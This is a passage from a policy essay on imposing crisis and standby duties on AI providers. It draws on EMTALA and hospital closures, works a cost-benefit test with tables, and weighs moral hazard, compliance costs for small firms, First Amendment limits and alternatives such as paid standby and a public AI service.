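The most serious difference is in how the two can pay to prepare for emergencies. An electricity company raises its prices to pay for storm crews, but an AI provider that raised its prices to pay for idle machines could lose business to a rival that had none. Imposing the same duty on every provider would remove much of that problem, though customers could still switch to models they run themselves.

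American hospitals show what can happen when a legislature imposes a duty to serve without paying for it. In the early 1980s, private hospitals in Chicago were sending more and more poor patients to the public Cook County Hospital. Doctors there studied 467 transfers in 1983 and found that 87% were due to inadequate insurance and 24% of the patients were in unstable condition.

Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA). A hospital that takes part in Medicare and has an emergency department must examine anyone who comes in. If the patient has an emergency, the hospital must stabilise them or arrange a proper transfer, whether or not they can pay. A hospital that refuses risks fines and exclusion from Medicare. Congress did not fund the duty, although other programmes give extra payments to hospitals with many poor patients.

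EMTALA gave patients a right that those in Chicago had lacked. But a hospital can escape the duty by closing its emergency department, and many departments closed. The emergency physician Renee Hsia and her colleagues counted 2,446 emergency departments outside rural areas in 1990 and 1,779 in 2009, a fall of 27%, while visits rose. Departments at for-profit hospitals and at hospitals with low profit margins closed at nearly twice the rate of others. It is unclear from this count how much of the decline was due to EMTALA, because hospitals were also merging and insurers were paying less. Still, an unfunded duty would be expected to produce this pattern.

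An AI provider could escape these duties much more easily than a utility could, by adding a line to its terms that bars customers from using its models in emergency work. Call centres and hospitals would then lose the service on ordinary days as well, or use it in breach of contract and have no claim when it failed.

Once the federal government has declared an emergency, the health secretary can also waive EMTALA penalties, usually for 72 hours, so that an overwhelmed hospital can send patients elsewhere to be examined. AI providers cannot build data centres during a crisis, just as hospitals cannot add beds during a flood. If lawmakers want more capacity in a crisis than on an ordinary day, someone has to pay for it beforehand.

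### When does spare capacity pay?

A simple test compares the cost of standby capacity with the losses it would prevent:

*p × h × L × s > yearly cost of the standby capacity*

Here *p* is the chance of a crisis in any year, *h* is how many hours it lasts, *L* is what customers and the public lose each hour without the service, and *s* is the share of that loss that the spare capacity would avoid.

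Suppose a provider could keep enough machines in reserve for $40 million a year. A crisis comes once in five years on average and lasts 48 hours, each hour causes $10 million in losses, and the reserve would prevent half of them. The yearly gain is 0.2 × 48 × $10 million × 0.5, or $48 million, so the reserve is worth buying. If a crisis comes once in ten years, the gain falls to $24 million, and a duty to keep the reserve would cost more than it saves. The reserve breaks even at one crisis every six years.

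Other changes matter just as much:

| Situation | Yearly gain | Yearly cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis every five years | $48 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Crisis every ten years | $24 million | $40 million | No |
| Every five years, but fallbacks halve the hourly loss | $24 million | $40 million | No |
| Every five years, but a priority list leaves the reserve only a tenth of the loss to avoid | $9.6 million | $40 million | No |
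| Every ten years, but the provider earns $20 million by renting out the reserve | $24 million | $20 million | Yes |

A priority list reduces the need for spare machines because critical customers use a small part of the total capacity. In the earlier flood example, emergency services, hospitals, power and telecoms needed 250 units from a provider that normally supplies 1,000, so the provider could lose three-quarters of its capacity and still serve them all. Other customers would lose some service for two days, but the provider would need no new machines. Spare capacity is useful mainly when a provider loses nearly everything, or when the critical customers' own demand jumps.

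Renting out the reserve would work like an interruptible gas contract. Researchers could use the machines cheaply on ordinary days if they accepted that the provider could cut them off without warning.

*L* would be the least certain number in any real calculation, because nobody has measured how much harm AI outages do. Ten million dollars an hour is not necessarily too high, since the US Department of Transportation values preventing a single death at more than $13 million. A rare disaster could also matter more than the frequent ones. If a crisis came once in 50 years, lasted two weeks and cost $20 million an hour, the same reserve would be worth $67 million a year. A regulator would need better data on harm to defend a large capacity requirement, but it could justify cheap duties, such as a tested emergency contact, without that data.

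Even if the reserve passes the test, a provider might not buy it on its own, because the provider would pay the $40 million while the $48 million would go to hospitals, patients and everyone else who kept the service.

### Would hospitals stop practising?

If the law promised service in every crisis, some hospitals would drop their drills to save money, a problem economists call moral hazard. The table shows that a good fallback can do as much as $40 million of standby machines, so a promise that led hospitals to neglect theirs could leave everyone worse off.

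Cohen's remark about infrastructure suggests that hospitals will tend to neglect their fallbacks anyway, because a tool that works every day is easy to forget. The law should therefore require hospitals to practice using their fallbacks, whether or not it imposes a duty on the provider. The provider could, for example, cut off a hospital's access for an hour every three months, at an agreed time. At the hospital with 100 record searches an hour, each drill would take about five hours of clinicians' time. It would also let the regulator measure *L* for that hospital.

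A crisis duty should also set a restoration deadline that hospitals can plan around. If the provider has to restore service to listed users within four hours, every hospital knows it must be able to manage alone for at least that long.

### Rules that small firms cannot afford

Staffing an emergency phone line around the clock takes about five full-time employees. At $150,000 each, that is $750,000 a year, which is 15% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million and less than 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. Ball adds that a rule aimed at today's most advanced models will cover many more developers in a few years, including small firms that cannot comply.

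A threshold based on dependence would work better. Besanson and Celani would regulate a company only after evidence showed that other products relied on it, and a crisis law could count the hospitals and call centres a company serves. A small company whose software translates emergency calls in a dozen states would be a difficult case, because exempting it would leave callers unprotected and imposing the full set of duties might bankrupt it.

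The duties can be split by cost. Any company with listed customers could afford to tell them automatically when its service fails and give notice before ending it. Only large providers, or small ones that are paid to do so, should have to maintain spare capacity and a second data centre. Small firms also rent their models and machines from much larger companies, so a duty on those companies would protect the translation service without requiring the small firm to build anything.

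### Is a model's answer protected speech?

The US Constitution limits the government's power to force companies to publish things. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered the Texas and Florida social media laws that Reid criticised. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that Texas could not interfere just to get a better balance of opinions.

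An AI provider could argue that deciding what its model will and won't answer is the same kind of choice, but the argument is untested. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company that left such decisions to AI software would have the same protection, but she did not answer the question. Either way, a law that forced a provider to answer questions that its own rules bar the model from answering would face a serious legal challenge.

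Most crisis duties, such as restoring service quickly, giving 60 days' notice or serving hospitals first, apply whatever the model's answers contain. The Supreme Court has even upheld some rules that affect what a company carries. In Turner Broadcasting v. FCC (1997), it voted five to four to let Congress make cable companies carry local television stations. A crisis law that didn't regulate answers would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, which is another reason to handle misuse filters by agreement with hospitals' security staff rather than by law.

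### Four alternatives to a utility duty

A legislature that wanted hospitals to keep their AI tools in a disaster could also rely on contracts, regulate the hospitals, pay for standby capacity or run a service itself. They protect against different kinds of failure:

| Alternative | Who pays | If the service breaks | If it is overloaded | If someone withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated contract | The hospital | Credits, or a second region if the hospital pays for one | Reserved capacity | Notice |
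| Duty on the hospital | The hospital | Staff use the fallback | Staff use the fallback | Staff use the fallback |
| Paid standby | Taxpayers or a levy | Reserve machines, if the same fault does not stop them | Extra capacity | Helps only if another provider holds the reserve |
| Public service | Taxpayers | A second service | Extra capacity | Protects against companies, but not against the government |

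Contracts already exist, and a large hospital group knows what it needs better than a regulator does. But each contract covers only one customer. A provider could sell guarantees for 700 units of capacity and have only 600 left after a flood, and no single customer would foresee the shortfall. A regulator could foresee it if providers had to report how much guaranteed capacity they had sold and how much they could deliver with their largest data centre out of action. This requirement would cost little and might be the most useful rule in a contract-based system.

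**A duty on the hospital** is the only option that helps with every kind of failure, including an export order or a cut cable. American hospitals already have to test their emergency plans, so regulators could require them to run some of those tests with the AI tools off. But fallbacks have limits. Nurses can read charts on paper, but a call centre cannot train its staff to speak 40 languages, and it may not be able to get interpreters in a regional disaster.

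Paid standby has worked in another private industry. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, U.S. airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies in return for the chance to compete for its peacetime business. In August 2021, the Pentagon called up 18 of these aircraft to help transport Afghanistan evacuees. AI companies that pledged tested capacity for hospitals could similarly get preference for government contracts.

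These duties can also be funded with cash in a competitive market. When Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, it could no longer count on monopolies to overcharge some customers and subsidise others, so it set up a fund that phone companies pay into to support service in places that are expensive to reach. If AI providers together earned $50 billion a year from business customers, a 0.5% levy would raise $250 million, enough for six reserves like the one in the example.

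Legal protection could be part of what providers get in return for these duties. Ball proposes protecting AI developers who accept private oversight from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A similar bargain could limit what a provider owes after an outage if it had passed its drills. Injured patients would then bear more of the loss, as Julius Strauss did after the New York blackout, so the law should pair any limit with a compensation fund.

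Under paid standby, companies may collect money for machines they would have had anyway, or for machines that don't work when needed. The government should pay only after the standby machines take over real requests in a surprise test.

**A public service** would appeal most to a government that fears being cut off from AI services. The ownership studies give no reason to expect such a service to recover from disasters faster than a private one. Narechania and Sitaraman note that Japan is building a public supercomputer for AI companies, and they argue that even a modest public option makes supply more reliable by adding another source. A public service might be cheaper to set up after a financial crash. A white paper summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests turning data centres left idle by the crash into a public cloud.

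Providing the machines would be easier than keeping the system ready for a crisis. Hospitals would need a model they had already tested on those machines, and engineers to keep it up to date in the years when nobody needed it. Researchers could use the system in normal times and give way in an emergency. The system should also run in more than one place. Crowcroft and colleagues want AI models to run on many smaller computers closer to their users, mainly to save energy and share access fairly. The same design could still provide some answers when a storm has cut a region off from the large data centres, provided the local machines had their own power.
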